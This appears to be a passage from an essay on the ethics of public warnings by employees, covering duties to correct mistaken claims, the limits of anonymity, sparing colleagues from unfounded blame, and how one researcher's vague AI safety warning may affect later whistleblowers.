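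Even a blameless mistake creates a duty to correct it. If Ana learns in July that the true rate was 6%, she should promptly tell the reporter and the power companies. If she keeps quiet, she is deceiving people from then on, however careful she was in June. The correction should reach the same audience as the warning where possible, and it should retract only what was mistaken. Ana should withdraw the 25% figure, but if the safety committee did refuse to look at her results, she has no reason to withdraw that claim.

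A company can make corrections more or less likely. If it answers Ana's warning by showing an independent expert its data, she can find out that she was wrong. If it threatens to sue her, her lawyer will probably advise her to admit nothing.

Anonymity makes it harder for an employee to fulfil most of the duties that come with warning the public. Listeners can't ask an unnamed person what she saw or whether she holds shares in a competitor, and she risks less if she exaggerates. But an employee who has to withhold her name, for example to protect her child's health insurance, can identify herself to a reporter or an independent body that will confirm her role, describe her interests in general terms and pass on any correction. If nobody can trace or reply to the author, the warning should contain enough evidence for others to check it without relying on her.

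False alarms can hurt colleagues as well as the company. Clifford's islanders accused particular people, and although a commission later cleared them, that may not have repaired the damage. Ana's evidence shows that a test was misleading, not that the head of testing meant it to be. She should criticise the test and leave out his name unless his own conduct is part of the danger. If she has named him and turns out to be wrong, she should clear him by name.

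Coxon's critics disagree about how he will affect people who give warnings after him. Lambert fears that people who want AI to develop as fast as possible will now treat every safety concern as delusion, including worries about cyberattacks that Lambert shares. Forlini thinks that because Coxon gave so few details, other researchers may find it easier to admit that they are uncomfortable without feeling they must first prove their case. Both could happen, making it easier for researchers to voice unease but harder for them to be believed when they report a failed test.
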